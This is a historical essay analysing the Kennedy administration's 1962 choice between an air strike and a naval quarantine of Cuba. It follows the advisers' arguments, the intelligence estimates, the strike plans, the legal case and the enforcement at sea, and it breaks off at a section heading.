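By the night of 18 October most of the advisers had tentatively settled on a blockade. Bundy reopened the question the next morning, after a sleepless night thinking about it. He argued that a blockade would not remove the missiles, that its effects would be slow and uncertain, and that publicity would bring United Nations pressure for a negotiated settlement. An air strike, he said, would remove the bases at once and present the world with an accomplished fact. Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, took notes of the day's discussion, published in Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

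Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state whom Kennedy had asked to advise him, agreed. He saw the missiles as a direct challenge from Khrushchev and a test of wills, and thought the sooner the showdown came the better. He also argued that the missiles were in the hands of a madman, meaning Castro, who would not feel the restraints that held back the Soviet leaders. This was the weakest part of his case, because the missiles belonged to a Soviet division, and Bundy had said on the 16th that Khrushchev was unlikely to give Castro nuclear warheads.

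Acheson's argument about time was better. As McCone summarised it in *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19*, a blockade would not remove the missiles, so they would become operational and "we can never again act". Taylor told Kennedy much the same thing on October 20. He expected the Soviets to camouflage the missiles so well that American pilots could no longer find them, and said the United States would then have to live with them.

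Rusk asked Taylor whether the United States dared to attack missiles that were already operational. According to the National Security Council minutes, Taylor replied that the risk of the Soviets firing them was smaller than the risk of letting them stay. He had little choice but to give that answer, because the president had just heard that 16 missiles were operational. But it weakened the claim that time was running out. If the United States could risk attacking 16 operational missiles, it might also risk attacking 20 or 24. The case for acting quickly now depended on how fast the danger grew and how well the Soviets could hide the missiles.

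The Joint Chiefs gave Kennedy other reasons to hurry when they met him on the morning of the 19th. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) transcribes the tape of the meeting. Taylor argued that American threats to defend Berlin would lose credibility if the United States did nothing effective in Cuba. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, thought a blockade would lead to war anyway, and that by then the missiles would be ready to hit airfields in the south-eastern United States.

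General Earle Wheeler, the Army chief of staff, pointed to a political deadline. Khrushchev had not yet announced that Cuba was a Soviet base or brought it into the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. If he did so, perhaps during a visit to the United States in November, an attack on Cuba would then openly challenge Soviet prestige. Wheeler's argument did not depend on when the missiles became operational or whether they could be hidden.

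Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon thought negotiation would fail because the Soviets, even if willing to talk, would demand concessions the United States could not accept. He believed that if the missiles stayed, Latin American governments would conclude that Washington was too frightened to act.

### The case for starting with the quarantine

On 20 October McNamara told Kennedy that a blockade would take a long time to get the missiles out, cause serious political trouble at home and perhaps make the United States look weaker. He thought these drawbacks were worth accepting to avoid a sudden attack that might set off a series of reprisals ending in general war. He also expected a blockade to cause the least trouble with American allies.

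He had been asking since the first evening what would happen after a strike. He said that even the smallest useful attack would need 50 to 100 sorties, and that he did not know how the two governments would stop at that point. On the 20th he added that an air strike would destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles, and that the Soviets could fire the rest from any mobile launchers that survived.

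Rusk wanted an action that would leave the great powers time to step back and work out a solution, instead of moving from one reprisal to the next. A blockade allowed this because the Soviet government could respond by turning its ships around. An air strike would kill Soviet soldiers in the first few minutes, and Khrushchev would have to decide how to answer. Rusk also ruled out a sudden strike because he believed it had no support in law or morality.

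Robert Kennedy made the moral argument most forcefully. On October 19 he compared a surprise strike to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. He said the United States had not been that kind of country for 175 years, and that a strike without warning would kill thousands of Cubans and many Russians. He also considered how a strike would affect the president and the American position in the world. He wanted an action that showed determination but left the Soviets room to pull back.

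Giving notice of a strike might have met part of Robert Kennedy's objection to a surprise attack. On October 20, President Kennedy asked about giving at least two hours' notice so that Soviet personnel could leave. Taylor said the military could accept 24 hours if the political benefit was worth it, but the President doubted that more than seven hours would have political value. The next day, according to McCone's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* (1962), McNamara and Taylor both warned that any notice might lead the Soviets to move missiles to unknown places and make them operational there. The military value of the strike therefore depended on surprise.

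Sorensen denied that this was the last chance to act. If, as everyone seemed to expect, Soviet ships did not force their way through the blockade, the build-up would end. His argument was a good answer to the fear that the Soviet force would keep growing, but it did not address the missiles already ashore. George Ball, the under secretary of state, hoped that photographs might show there were no warheads in Cuba, in which case an effective blockade would keep the missiles from becoming operational. However, the warheads had already arrived.

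Meeker raised a different problem with the strike by asking who would govern Cuba afterwards. If Castro survived, the United States might be worse off than before. After a pause, Edwin Martin, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, said the attack might topple Castro. Others thought an invasion might have to follow.

### Who changed position

| Adviser | 16 October | 19 October | 20–21 October |
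|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Wide strike after more photography, no invasion | Strike within days | Immediate strike, with invasion to follow |
| Bundy | Drawn to a strike on the missiles alone | Surprise strike | Presents the strike plan |
| McCone | Absent | Quick strike | Blockade with a 72-hour ultimatum, no surprise attack |
| Robert Kennedy | Suggests it may be better to fight now | Blockade first | Blockade first, with a strike kept possible |
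| Rusk | Quick strike or propaganda | An action followed by a pause | Blockade |
| McNamara | Sets out the blockade | Blockade | Blockade |

Bundy changed his position twice. Between the first evening and the morning of the 19th he came to favour no action, because he feared what the Soviets would do in Berlin. According to Naftali and Zelikow, he changed his mind overnight and told Kennedy so. Kennedy, who still leaned towards a blockade, asked Bundy to keep the air strike option open until he returned from a campaign trip.

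Robert Kennedy's position changed more. On the 16th he had asked whether it might be better to get a war over with, and wondered aloud about staging an incident to justify one. The records include the arguments he made on the 19th but not what first changed his mind. He remained willing to use force. On the afternoon of the 19th he said that eliminating the threat now would be better for later generations, and on the 20th he repeated Taylor's point about a last chance.

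During the afternoon of the 19th, McNamara and the other military representatives came to accept that the United States could still attack after starting a blockade. Meeker noticed that Robert Kennedy paid particular attention to this. By the end of the day, Robert Kennedy firmly favoured a blockade as the first step, since it no longer seemed to rule out the other options.

The participants had spent the day in two groups, one writing a plan for the blockade and the other a plan for the strike, before criticising each other's work. That afternoon they examined the blockade plan for about two hours and the strike plan for little more than half an hour. The difference does not prove that they had already decided, because the blockade plan was ready earlier and was more complete.

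McCone's final position is harder to classify. On the 20th Robert Kennedy told the president that McCone supported Bundy's strike plan with minor variations, but later in the meeting McCone said he opposed an air strike and thought a blockade was not enough. He proposed starting with a blockade and threatening a strike if the Soviets did not dismantle the missiles within 72 hours.

### What analysts expected the Soviets to do

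The intelligence agencies produced two estimates of Soviet reactions while the advisers argued. Excerpts from the first, dated 19 October, are in Teaching American History's *Soviet Reactions to Certain U.S. Courses of Action on Cuba* (1962).

| American action | Soviet reaction expected on 19 October |
|---|---|
| Accept the missiles | Build up a force well beyond a token one |
| Warn Khrushchev and press for withdrawal | Continue the deployment and propose talks on foreign bases |
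| Warn Castro | Slight chance of a Soviet retreat, but probably the same result |
| Impose a total blockade | Apply strong direct pressure elsewhere to end it |
| Strike the missiles, strike more widely or invade | Come under great pressure to retaliate, and almost certainly consider doing so outside Cuba |

Advocates of a strike could find support in the last forecast. The analysts did not believe the Soviet Union would attack the United States, even if some of the missiles in Cuba were operational and survived the raid. Moscow had no public treaty with Cuba and had not admitted to bases there, so it could treat an American attack as a matter that did not directly involve the Soviet Union.

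But the analysts also warned that Soviet leaders might miscalculate again under pressure, and that a series of actions and reactions could end in general war. They expected Soviet leaders to face pressure to retaliate whether the United States hit only the missiles or invaded the whole island. This weakened the main argument for a small strike, that a limited attack would provoke a limited response.

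McNamara used the second estimate, dated 20 October, to support the blockade. He told Kennedy that the analysts did not expect the Soviets to use force to push their ships through, a forecast that proved correct. Charles Bohlen, a diplomat with long experience of Moscow, went further, expecting the Soviets to respond only with political measures at the United Nations.

Kennedy had reason to be cautious about all such predictions, since the same agencies had told him in September that Khrushchev would not send the missiles. On 22 October Smith, the acting head of the CIA's estimates office, told McCone in *Memorandum from Acting Director of the Office of National Estimates Smith* that he did not expect the Soviets to promise to withdraw the missiles, but Khrushchev did so six days later. Smith was better at seeing why Khrushchev might make that promise. He thought the president's speech could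 leave the Soviets unsure whether a direct attack would follow, and he expected them to concentrate on preventing one.

### Kennedy's decision

Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs on October 19 that Berlin made his choice hard. An attack on Cuba would give the Soviets an excuse to take the city by force, and he could respond only with nuclear weapons. Europeans cared about Berlin and not about Cuba, he said, so they would blame him for losing Berlin over Cuba. He was thinking of 1956, when the Soviet Union crushed a revolt in Hungary while Britain and France were attacking Egypt.

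Kennedy did not think doing nothing would protect Berlin, because he expected Khrushchev to wait until all the missiles in Cuba were ready and then put pressure on the city. LeMay replied that a firm stand in Cuba would make the Soviets more careful in Berlin, and that they had backed down from firm stands before. Kennedy did not believe the Soviets could watch an American air strike kill many Russians and do nothing. A blockade of Cuba might lead to a Soviet blockade of Berlin, but that was less dangerous than the seizure of the city that an air strike might provoke, and a blockade gave Kennedy more control over what came next.

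At the National Security Council meeting the next day, several advisers proposed combining the two courses. Robert Kennedy suggested waiting briefly after the blockade began, then striking if the Soviets went on building. Dillon also mentioned an interval of 72 hours. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, wanted a blockade first, then a strike with enough warning for Russians to leave the target areas.

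McCone, by contrast, wanted to tell the Soviets the deadline. An ultimatum would have made the threat clear, but it would also have committed Kennedy to an attack on a fixed date and given Soviet crews three days to prepare. McNamara thought an ultimatum was too risky. A deadline 72 hours after the quarantine took effect would have fallen on 27 October, the day the last MRBM launchers became ready.

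Kennedy accepted the proposal to begin with a blockade but set no date for an air strike. He would see whether work on the sites stopped, and have aircraft ready to attack the missiles within about three days. He acknowledged that the United States might later wish it had acted earlier.

Kennedy still wanted any air strike to hit only the missiles. He thought the Soviet bombers in Cuba did not affect the balance of power and that the United States could live with them. According to the strike group's plan in the Office of the Historian's *Paper, October 20*, the people who first suggested such a narrow strike had by then given it up. They now also wanted to hit anti-aircraft missiles, high-performance aircraft and nuclear storage sites, then impose a blockade that kept out all Soviet-bloc shipping.

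### The strike plan of 21 October

On Sunday morning, 21 October, Kennedy reviewed the air strike once more with General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded it. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* record that McCone had calculated, from the number of trips made by a suspected missile ship, that about 48 missiles had reached Cuba. American aircraft had located about 30 of them. Taylor said the strike could destroy at most 90 per cent of the known missiles.

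| Step | Missiles |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be in Cuba | 48 |
| Located | 30 |
| Located and destroyed, at 90 per cent | 27 |
| Located but missed | 3 |
| Not located | 18 |
| Left after the strike | 21 |

The attack would thus have destroyed only about 56 per cent of the missiles even if it went as well as Taylor hoped. A perfect raid on the known missiles would still have left 18. The estimate of 48 missiles was somewhat too high. The Soviets later shipped home 42, of which the same attack would have left about 15.

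In the meeting notes that quote Taylor directly, his 90 percent figure for an air strike covered only the missiles that the Americans had found. LeMay gave the Joint Chiefs the same figure for known targets that afternoon. McCone's own memorandum of the meeting could be misread as giving a 90 percent chance of destroying every missile. He wrote that an air strike could not provide absolute assurance of destroying all the missiles, and that McNamara and Taylor indicated "a 90 per cent probability".

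The size of the attack depended on what it included:

- About 250 sorties would hit the launchers, with six aircraft for each of 32 to 36 launchers.
- Another 100 or so would attack five anti-aircraft missile sites and cover three MiG airfields.
- Adding the destruction of the MiGs and the IL-28 bombers would bring the total to 500.
- The Joint Chiefs' plan that McNamara had described the day before involved 800.

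The 50-sortie attack of a few days earlier had therefore grown at least fivefold, and Kennedy gave up his preference for hitting only the missiles. He agreed that any strike should probably include the MiGs and the bombers. Sweeney strongly recommended this, and any surviving fighters could interfere with later raids.

The CIA's representatives told the meeting that 8 to 12 missiles were operational. They thought the crews could keep the missiles indefinitely at two and a half to four hours' notice, including a countdown of 20 to 40 minutes. The first wave of American aircraft would give 10 minutes of warning, the second wave 40 minutes, and the third wave more. A crew with only the countdown left might therefore launch before the second wave arrived.

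Soviet crews needed many more hours to prepare a launch than the CIA thought, so the main danger came from missiles that survived the raid. After a raid that killed hundreds of people around them but left a dozen or more missiles, Soviet officers would have had most of a day to prepare a launch. American estimators thought Moscow would not order one.

Taylor, Sweeney and McNamara all said at the meeting that more strikes must follow the first raid on later days, and that these would lead inevitably to an invasion. The first landing units could arrive within seven days of the start of the air attack. Earlier in the week, planners had assumed in the Office of the Historian's *Standing Committee Paper, October 18* that a large air attack would almost inevitably grow into an invasion, because Cuba would hit American territory or the base at Guantánamo, or because Cubans would rise against Castro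 and need help.

On the 19th, Bundy had spoken of a clean surgical operation, but by the 21st the alternative to the quarantine had become several days of bombing followed by a landing. The planners did not know that the landing force would have faced tactical nuclear weapons and an army several times larger than they supposed.

President Kennedy asked for opinions before the meeting ended. Sweeney favoured attacking on Monday morning, and Taylor also recommended attacking then, without warning. McNamara opposed it. Robert Kennedy repeated his objection to a Pearl Harbor type attack and said it could lead to general nuclear war. He wanted to start with the blockade and "play for the breaks". McCone agreed with him but wanted the forces ready for a strike and then an invasion. The President kept to his decision of the previous day.

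### A simple rule for the choice

Supporters of the air strike and of the quarantine differed over how likely the quarantine was to succeed and how much worse a later strike would be than an immediate one. Some invented numbers, which no participant used, show how these two judgements combine.

Suppose that a strike now costs 100 units, counting deaths, the risk of wider war and damage to alliances. The quarantine costs 10. If it succeeds, the missiles leave and there is nothing more to pay. If it fails, the United States attacks later at a cost of 130, because more missiles are ready and the Soviets have had time to prepare. If *p* is the chance that the quarantine succeeds, the expected cost of trying it first is:

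10 + (1 − *p*) × 130

This comes to less than 100 when *p* is more than about 31 per cent. If the later strike costs 200, the quarantine needs a better than 55 per cent chance of success. More generally, let *S* be the cost of a strike now, *Q* the cost of the quarantine and *L* the cost of a later strike. Starting with the quarantine is better when:

*p* > 1 − (*S* − *Q*) / *L*

| Cost of the later strike | Chance of success the quarantine needs |
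|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 130 | 31% |
| 200 | 55% |
| 900 | 90% |

Taylor and Acheson in effect put the harm from waiting near the bottom of the table. If a later strike was impossible, a failed quarantine meant living with the missiles, so the quarantine would have to be very likely to succeed. Robert Kennedy's combined plan assumed that waiting would do less harm. A later strike would be more dangerous militarily because more missiles would be operational, but it would do less political damage because it would no longer be a surprise attack and the Soviets would have had a chance to withdraw.

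The rule treats success as all or nothing, although the quarantine could keep out the IRBMs and still leave the MRBMs in place. It omits the concessions a settlement would require, which McNamara expected to include giving up the missiles in Turkey and Italy. It also treats the chance of success as fixed, when Khrushchev was more likely to withdraw if he believed that an attack would follow. Keeping a strike ready could therefore make the quarantine more likely to succeed.

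A more serious weakness is that a single number for the expected harm of a strike obscures the small chance of nuclear war. An adviser who assumed that an immediate strike raised this risk even slightly could make the estimate many times larger, and no evidence available in 1962 could have settled the figure. The rule also assumes one decision at the start and one later, but Kennedy could look at new photographs each day and decide again, which was partly why he valued the quarantine.

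### Whether the quarantine gave up the strike

On 19 October Taylor said that choosing a blockade meant abandoning the air strike, which would be feasible for only a few more days. If he was right, Kennedy could not fall back on the air strike if a blockade failed.

The preparations of the following week contradict him. On the 21st Kennedy ordered the military to be ready to attack on Monday morning or any time later that week. That afternoon planners were told to cut the preparation time for an invasion from seven days to five, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*. Taylor told the other Chiefs, "There will be no air strike, but it is in the offing."

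Planning for an air strike continued after the quarantine took effect. On 25 October a group under Dillon drafted a strike scenario, set out in the Office of the Historian's *Paper prepared by Dillon’s group, October 25*. The White House would first announce that work on the missiles was continuing and repeat its warning. Aircraft would drop leaflets telling people to leave the target areas, and at the moment of attack Khrushchev would receive a letter calling for immediate talks. The next day a State Department committee under Walt Rostow wanted an air strike "ready on an emergency basis" while diplomacy went on, according to the Office of the Historian's *Rough notes of Rostow committee meeting, October 26*.

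Taylor was right that he would lose the chance for the surprise strike he wanted. Once Kennedy had announced that the missiles had been found, American pilots could no longer catch the crews unaware. The Soviets began to cover and disperse their equipment, and more launchers became ready. Dillon's leaflets would have further reduced the surprise.

Taylor and LeMay overestimated how well the missiles could be hidden. On the 16th Taylor had expected them to be moved under the trees almost at once, and LeMay told Kennedy that they would disappear into the woods. Naftali and Zelikow point out that the MRBMs were far too large to move into dense woods, especially with their equipment, and that American officials took a few more days to understand this. The sites remained visible to reconnaissance aircraft throughout the quarantine.

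American forces were also growing stronger. After the meeting on the 19th, McNamara told Taylor that more aircraft were becoming available for an attack every day, and Taylor answered that the number of civilian targets was rising too.

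## Setting up and enforcing the quarantine

Kennedy announced the quarantine at 7 p.m. Washington time on 22 October 1962, and it took effect 39 hours later. By then Khrushchev had ordered the ships carrying missiles to turn back. In the first twelve days American sailors boarded only one ship on its way to Cuba, a Lebanese freighter that carried no weapons.

### The legal case

Kennedy's lawyers disagreed about what would make a blockade lawful. On 19 October Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general, told the other advisers that the president had ample authority under American law to act without a declaration of war. He thought the United States could claim self-defence under international law.

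Meeker also saw no need to declare war, but he doubted the claim of self-defence. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force with a few exceptions, and his notes, published by Teaching American History, list the ones he considered:

- A state may use force against an armed attack, but the missiles in Cuba did not amount to an attack on anyone.
- The United Nations may vote for collective action. Meeker saw no chance of a resolution from the Security Council and little certainty of one from the General Assembly.
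- Regional organisations may deal with threats to peace in their own area. The American republics had a mutual defence pact, the Rio Treaty, under which their Organ of Consultation could recommend measures up to armed force by a two-thirds vote.

Meeker based his case on the Rio Treaty, but Article 53 of the UN Charter requires the Security Council to authorise any "enforcement action" by a regional body. He thought the United States could argue reasonably well that a quarantine was not enforcement action, though he did not write down the argument. He also said Washington could in any event prevent the Security Council from voting against the quarantine.

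Acheson thought self-defence was sufficient justification and refused to make American action depend on a vote by the Organization of American States (OAS). His position suited anyone who wanted a surprise air strike, because Washington could not consult the other members beforehand without giving the secret away. But if the United States claimed self-defence because of Soviet missiles in Cuba, it would have had trouble denying the same right to the Soviet Union, which faced American missiles in Turkey. Thompson told the group that the Soviets considered legality important and that the United States needed a strong case.

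Robert Kennedy worried more about losing the vote. He said the president would be in an impossible position if he went to the OAS and failed. Martin expected 14 votes at once and 17 to 19 within a day. Fourteen was the minimum for a two-thirds majority of the 20 governments taking part. When Meeker said that a blockade was legal if the Organ of Consultation passed a resolution, Robert Kennedy answered, "That's all political; it's not legal."

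On 23 October the governments approved the resolution by 19 votes to none. Uruguay abstained because its delegate had no instructions, but added its support two days later. Brazil voted in favour, then announced the next day that it did not support force that might violate a country's territory. Argentina, Venezuela and the Dominican Republic later offered warships.

Kennedy signed the proclamation that evening, citing the OAS resolution and one that Congress had passed earlier in the month. The OAS resolution, as quoted in the White House text, authorized more than a quarantine. It allowed member states to use armed force both to stop Cuba from receiving additional threatening weapons and to prevent the missiles already there from becoming an active threat. Kennedy could have cited the second provision to justify an air strike.

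### Keeping the measure limited

Officials called the plan a "limited sea blockade" until the day of Kennedy's speech, according to the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, a day-by-day report by the chief of naval operations. The new name, "quarantine", made the measure sound less like an act of war, and Kennedy and his advisers made several practical choices with the same purpose.

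The administration chose to leave fuel off the list of prohibited goods. National Security Council minutes show that on 20 October Ball wanted to stop all petroleum products from reaching Cuba. Rusk replied that this would blur the difference between getting rid of the missiles and bringing down Castro. Kennedy preferred to put off adding fuel, possibly for up to a week. The omission soon mattered, because the first Soviet ship the Navy challenged was a tanker.

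Thompson asked for at least 24 hours between the announcement and enforcement, so that the Soviet government could send instructions to its captains. Kennedy allowed considerably longer, though Khrushchev needed only about eight hours to order his missile ships home. If American destroyers had begun stopping ships as soon as Kennedy spoke, some captains would have had to decide for themselves whether to resist.

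The position of the interception line also affected how much time Khrushchev had. According to the Council on Foreign Relations series *TWE Remembers*, the Navy first proposed to meet Soviet ships 800 miles from Cuba, largely to stay beyond the reach of Soviet fighters. Kennedy changed this at the British ambassador's suggestion, and the Navy drew its line along an arc 500 miles from Cape Maisí, Cuba's eastern tip. The arc was still out of range of the IL-28 bombers. The change gave a freighter travelling at 15 knots about 20 more hours before it reached the line.

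Twelve destroyers were stationed 47 miles apart along the arc, supported by two cruisers and the aircraft carrier *Essex*, whose planes searched for approaching ships. At the end of October the Navy moved the line closer to Cuba. *A New Look at the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Garthoff, Poole and Barlow, 1992) explains that air surveillance had shown the Cuban air force was in no condition to attack the quarantine force, and that a shorter line needed fewer ships.

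The rules for stopping a ship gave its captain several chances to comply. A destroyer captain was to proceed in this order:

1. Signal the ship to stop, using flags, lights, radio and loudspeakers, with a Russian speaker to hail Soviet crews.
2. Fire warning shots across the bow.
3. Damage a non-vital part of the ship, avoiding death or injury if possible.
4. Send a party aboard to check the manifest and inspect the cargo.
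5. If the ship's master refused a search, seize the vessel and take it to an American port.
6. If the crew put up organised resistance to the boarding party, destroy the ship.

Under the proclamation, American forces were to let a suspect ship choose another destination, wherever possible, before seizing it. Even so, the rules could have allowed a destroyer captain to go from signaling a Soviet merchant ship by flag to sinking it in a single encounter.

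Standard Navy rules let local commanders decide when to use force. But according to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his advisers supervised the quarantine closely to give the Soviets as much time as possible and to prevent anyone from boarding a Soviet ship before Washington had considered it. Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, wanted no ship sunk "unless absolutely necessary".

This supervision led to a quarrel on the 24th between McNamara and Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations. Gilpatric recalled that McNamara asked what would happen if a Soviet ship refused to stop, and that Anderson angrily told him it was none of his business. Anderson denied this. He said he had explained privately that a destroyer had left the line to follow a submarine, and had then jokingly suggested that McNamara leave the Navy to handle it. Garthoff and colleagues think the two versions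 cannot be reconciled.

### What happened at sea

In the popular version of the crisis, Soviet missile ships sailed up to the American line on 24 October and turned back at the last moment. Rusk said that day that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and that the other fellow had just blinked. Robert Kennedy later wrote in *Thirteen Days* that two Soviet ships had come within a few miles of the line.

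Dobbs (2008), in *One Minute to Midnight*, plotted the positions of both fleets and found that the closest missile ships, the *Kimovsk* and the *Yuri Gagarin*, were more than 500 nautical miles from the quarantine line on the morning of October 24 and already heading home. Soviet records show that Moscow ordered 16 missile-carrying ships to turn back early on the 23rd. An American naval officer, Captain Isaac Kidd, independently noted on the 25th that the ships had turned at 3 a.m. Washington time on the 23rd. Because the Soviet and American records agree, Dobbs's account is much more reliable than the memoir.

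The mistake arose because intelligence was slow. At 8:45 p.m. on the 23rd, McNamara asked which ships the Navy would intercept first, and the admirals chose the *Kimovsk* and the *Gagarin*, which had turned back almost 18 hours earlier. The National Security Agency, which tracked the ships by their radio signals, received reports overnight that some were reversing course, but found them inconclusive. According to Dobbs, it did not tell the Navy's plotting room until 10:40 a.m. on the 24th. Kennedy then ordered the *Essex* to leave the ships alone. At 5 p.m. that day, McCone was still recording reports that the *Kimovsk* had turned around when a Navy vessel confronted it.

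Kennedy's advisers therefore kept expecting a clash for more than a day after Khrushchev decided to avoid one. Other reports had added to their fears, including a claim passed on by the FBI that Soviet crews would resist a search and risk being sunk because Moscow wanted to demonstrate its strength. But Garthoff and colleagues report that Khrushchev rejected suggestions that his ships try to run the blockade.

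| Ship | Type or cargo | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimovsk* and *Yuri Gagarin* | Missile-carrying ships | Turned back on 23 October |
| *Poltava* | Freighter suspected of carrying missiles | Turned back before reaching the line |
| *Aleksandrovsk* and its escort *Almatyevsk* | Nuclear warheads | Reached La Isabela at dawn on 23 October |
| *Divnogorsk*, *Dubno* and *Nikolaevsk* | Soviet ships already close to Cuba | Continued to Cuba on Khrushchev's orders |
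| *Bucharest* | Soviet tanker | Answered a challenge on 25 October and sailed on |
| *Völkerfreundschaft* | East German cruise ship | Sailed on after a destroyer had followed it on 25 October |
| *Marucla* | Lebanese freighter with general cargo | Stopped for a search on 26 October and sailed on |
| *Groznyy* | Soviet tanker with crude oil and ammonia | Waited outside the line, then headed for Cuba on 1 November |

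Once the missile ships had turned back, Kennedy's advisers had to decide whether to stop any others. At the White House on the afternoon of the 24th, Ball argued for leaving the remaining ships alone, since the Soviets seemed to have recalled all those with offensive weapons. Admiral Claude Ricketts, Anderson's deputy, said it would look bad to declare a blockade and then not intercept a ship. Most of the group came to agree with him. They sent aircraft to photograph the decks of the ships that had turned back rather than chase them.

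The Navy had orders overnight not to let the tanker *Bucharest* through, but it lost track of the ship and found it again inside the line. At 7:15 a.m. on the 25th, the destroyer *Gearing* challenged it by flashing light. After they exchanged greetings, the Soviet captain asked what goods were prohibited and said he was carrying only petroleum. Photographs showed nothing on deck. Because fuel was not on the list of prohibited goods, Kennedy could let the tanker go without abandoning his rules.

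That morning he also ordered the Navy not to board a Soviet-bloc ship first. Gilpatric told the Navy to find and board a ship from outside the bloc that day. The Navy preferred a British one. The hasty search scattered several destroyers from their positions. The destroyer *Pierce* approached what its crew thought was the freighter *Marucla*, but it was an East German cruise ship. There was then a false report that the *Marucla* had turned round. A plane from the *Essex* finally found the freighter at 9 p.m., and the *Pierce* and another destroyer, the *Joseph P. Kennedy*, reached it before midnight.

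The boarding party went aboard the *Marucla* at 7:50 a.m. on the 26th. The manifest listed sulphur, asbestos, newsprint, lathes and car parts, and there were twelve trucks on deck. The sailors opened one hold to look at some "electro-measuring instruments", found nothing prohibited and left after half an hour. The ship set off again for Havana two hours later.

Kennedy had shown that the Navy would stop and search ships, and he had done it without putting Khrushchev in the position of having to defend a Soviet crew. But the search did not show whether a Soviet captain would let Americans aboard. The Navy had planned to stop the *Groznyy* next and sent a destroyer towards it, but then called the destroyer back.

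The Soviet government helped to avoid a test of the quarantine by asking the State Department to define the area in which its ships could be intercepted. American officials drew two overlapping circles, each 500 miles in radius, around Havana and Cape Maisí. By 31 October, according to the Navy Department Library, the *Groznyy* and three other ships were stationary outside the zone. When they moved towards Cuba the next evening, American captains had orders to identify ships and let them pass unless a higher authority approved a boarding.

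### What had landed and what stayed out

The quarantine could stop only weapons still on their way to Cuba, not those already there. Garthoff and colleagues estimate that when it took effect, 42,000 of a planned 45,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, along with every MRBM.

| Weapons planned, excluding training missiles | In Cuba on 24 October | Kept out |
|---|---|---|
| 36 MRBMs | 36 | 0 |
| 36 MRBM warheads | 36 | 0 |
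| 24 IRBMs | 0 | 24 |
| 24 IRBM warheads | 24, still aboard the *Aleksandrovsk* | 0 |

The ships that turned back were carrying 40 per cent of the planned missiles, all of them IRBMs. This left 16 of the 40 planned launchers without missiles. Soviet troops could still finish the IRBM sites, but the sites would be useless until another convoy got through.

Khrushchev recalled the IRBMs in response to Kennedy's announcement, before any American warship could stop them. The warships gave him a reason not to send them again. Recalling them did not mean that he had agreed to give up the missiles already in Cuba. Garthoff and colleagues think that from 22 to 24 October he expected Washington to accept those. A blockade could encourage this hope because it applied only to new deliveries.

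The warheads for the MRBMs arrived before anyone could have stopped them. The freighter *Indigirka* landed 90 warheads, 36 of them for the MRBMs, at Mariel on 4 October, ten days before the U-2 photographed the missile sites (Norris 2012, *The Cuban Missile Crisis*).

The *Aleksandrovsk* came much closer to being caught. It reached La Isabela, on the north coast, at dawn on 23 October with another 68 warheads, little more than a day before enforcement began. The 24 warheads for the IRBMs stayed aboard because their missiles never arrived, and the ship left for home with them on 5 November. The other 44 must have been for shorter-range weapons.

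A slightly earlier quarantine would probably not have stopped the *Aleksandrovsk*. The ship had almost certainly passed the future line by the time Kennedy spoke, because otherwise it would have had to cover several hundred miles overnight. On the 20th Kennedy had talked of starting the blockade on Sunday the 21st, and Rusk had asked him to wait at least until Monday so the United States could consult its allies. But many of the destroyers were still on their way to a rendezvous on Monday, and the Navy would have had to know which ship to look for. If it had found the *Aleksandrovsk*, its sailors might have had to force their way aboard a ship carrying nuclear weapons.

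The quarantine also did not cover aircraft. Taylor had warned on the 20th that the Soviets could fly warheads to Cuba, and McNamara had replied that the United States should shoot down any plane known to be carrying them. The CIA's *Supplement 5 to Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), issued on the evening of the 24th, calculated that a Tu-114 airliner could carry up to ten warheads from northern Russia without landing or crossing another country. Four such flights could have delivered enough for every MRBM. The Joint Chiefs had planned an air quarantine but postponed it, and on the 25th McNamara and Anderson were still discussing how to do it. The gap did little harm because the warheads were already in Cuba.

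Work on the missile sites did not slow. The analysts' supplement of 26 October, in the Office of the Historian's collection, reported no sign that the Soviets meant to move or dismantle them. That day Kennedy authorised a public statement that the work was continuing, and repeated that it must stop.

### The next steps

By 25 October McNamara and Gilpatric were worried that the situation would become "static" while the Soviets kept building. They urgently asked Admiral William Lee and Captain William Houser for a plan to tighten the blockade, which they produced in three hours. Their suggestions included a longer list of prohibited goods, interceptions only a few miles off Cuba, and a ban on submarines travelling submerged. Kennedy could also still use the options he and his advisers had discussed before the quarantine began.

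| Next step | Direct effect | Likely signal to Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Add fuel to the list | Stops tankers and damages Cuba's economy | Washington is now putting pressure on Castro's government as well as on the missile force |
| Add all weapons | Stops anti-aircraft missiles and other arms for Cuba's defence | The distinction between offensive and defensive arms no longer protects Soviet shipments |
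| Intercept ships just off Cuba | Brings American warships within easy reach of forces on the island | Washington is ready to fight near the coast |
| Ban submerged submarines | Extends the rules from merchant ships to the Soviet navy | American commanders will confront Soviet warships |
| Enforce the quarantine in the air | Closes the route for warheads by plane | Washington will risk shooting down a Soviet aircraft |

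Adding fuel was the easiest of these steps. McNamara could do it on his own authority, without another OAS vote, and American captains already knew how to stop a tanker. But it would have changed the meaning of the quarantine. Khrushchev could give up missile shipments and keep an ally, but a fuel embargo might have convinced him that Washington would keep pressuring Cuba after the missiles were gone. Rusk had wanted to avoid that confusion of aims.

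A ban on fuel would also have been slow. The shortage would not have hurt Cuba until it used up its reserves, and Soviet leaders would then have had to decide that ending the damage mattered more than keeping the missiles. The last MRBM launchers became ready two days after Lee and Houser delivered their plan.

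## Raising the pressure and agreeing terms for withdrawal

On 26 October Kennedy told his advisers that the quarantine would not get the missiles out of Cuba. According to the National Security Archive, he saw only two ways to remove them: negotiate, perhaps by trading away the Jupiters in Turkey, or "go in and take them out". Over the next two days he prepared for an attack while negotiating, and on the 28th Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

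### Pressure and proposals, 24–26 October

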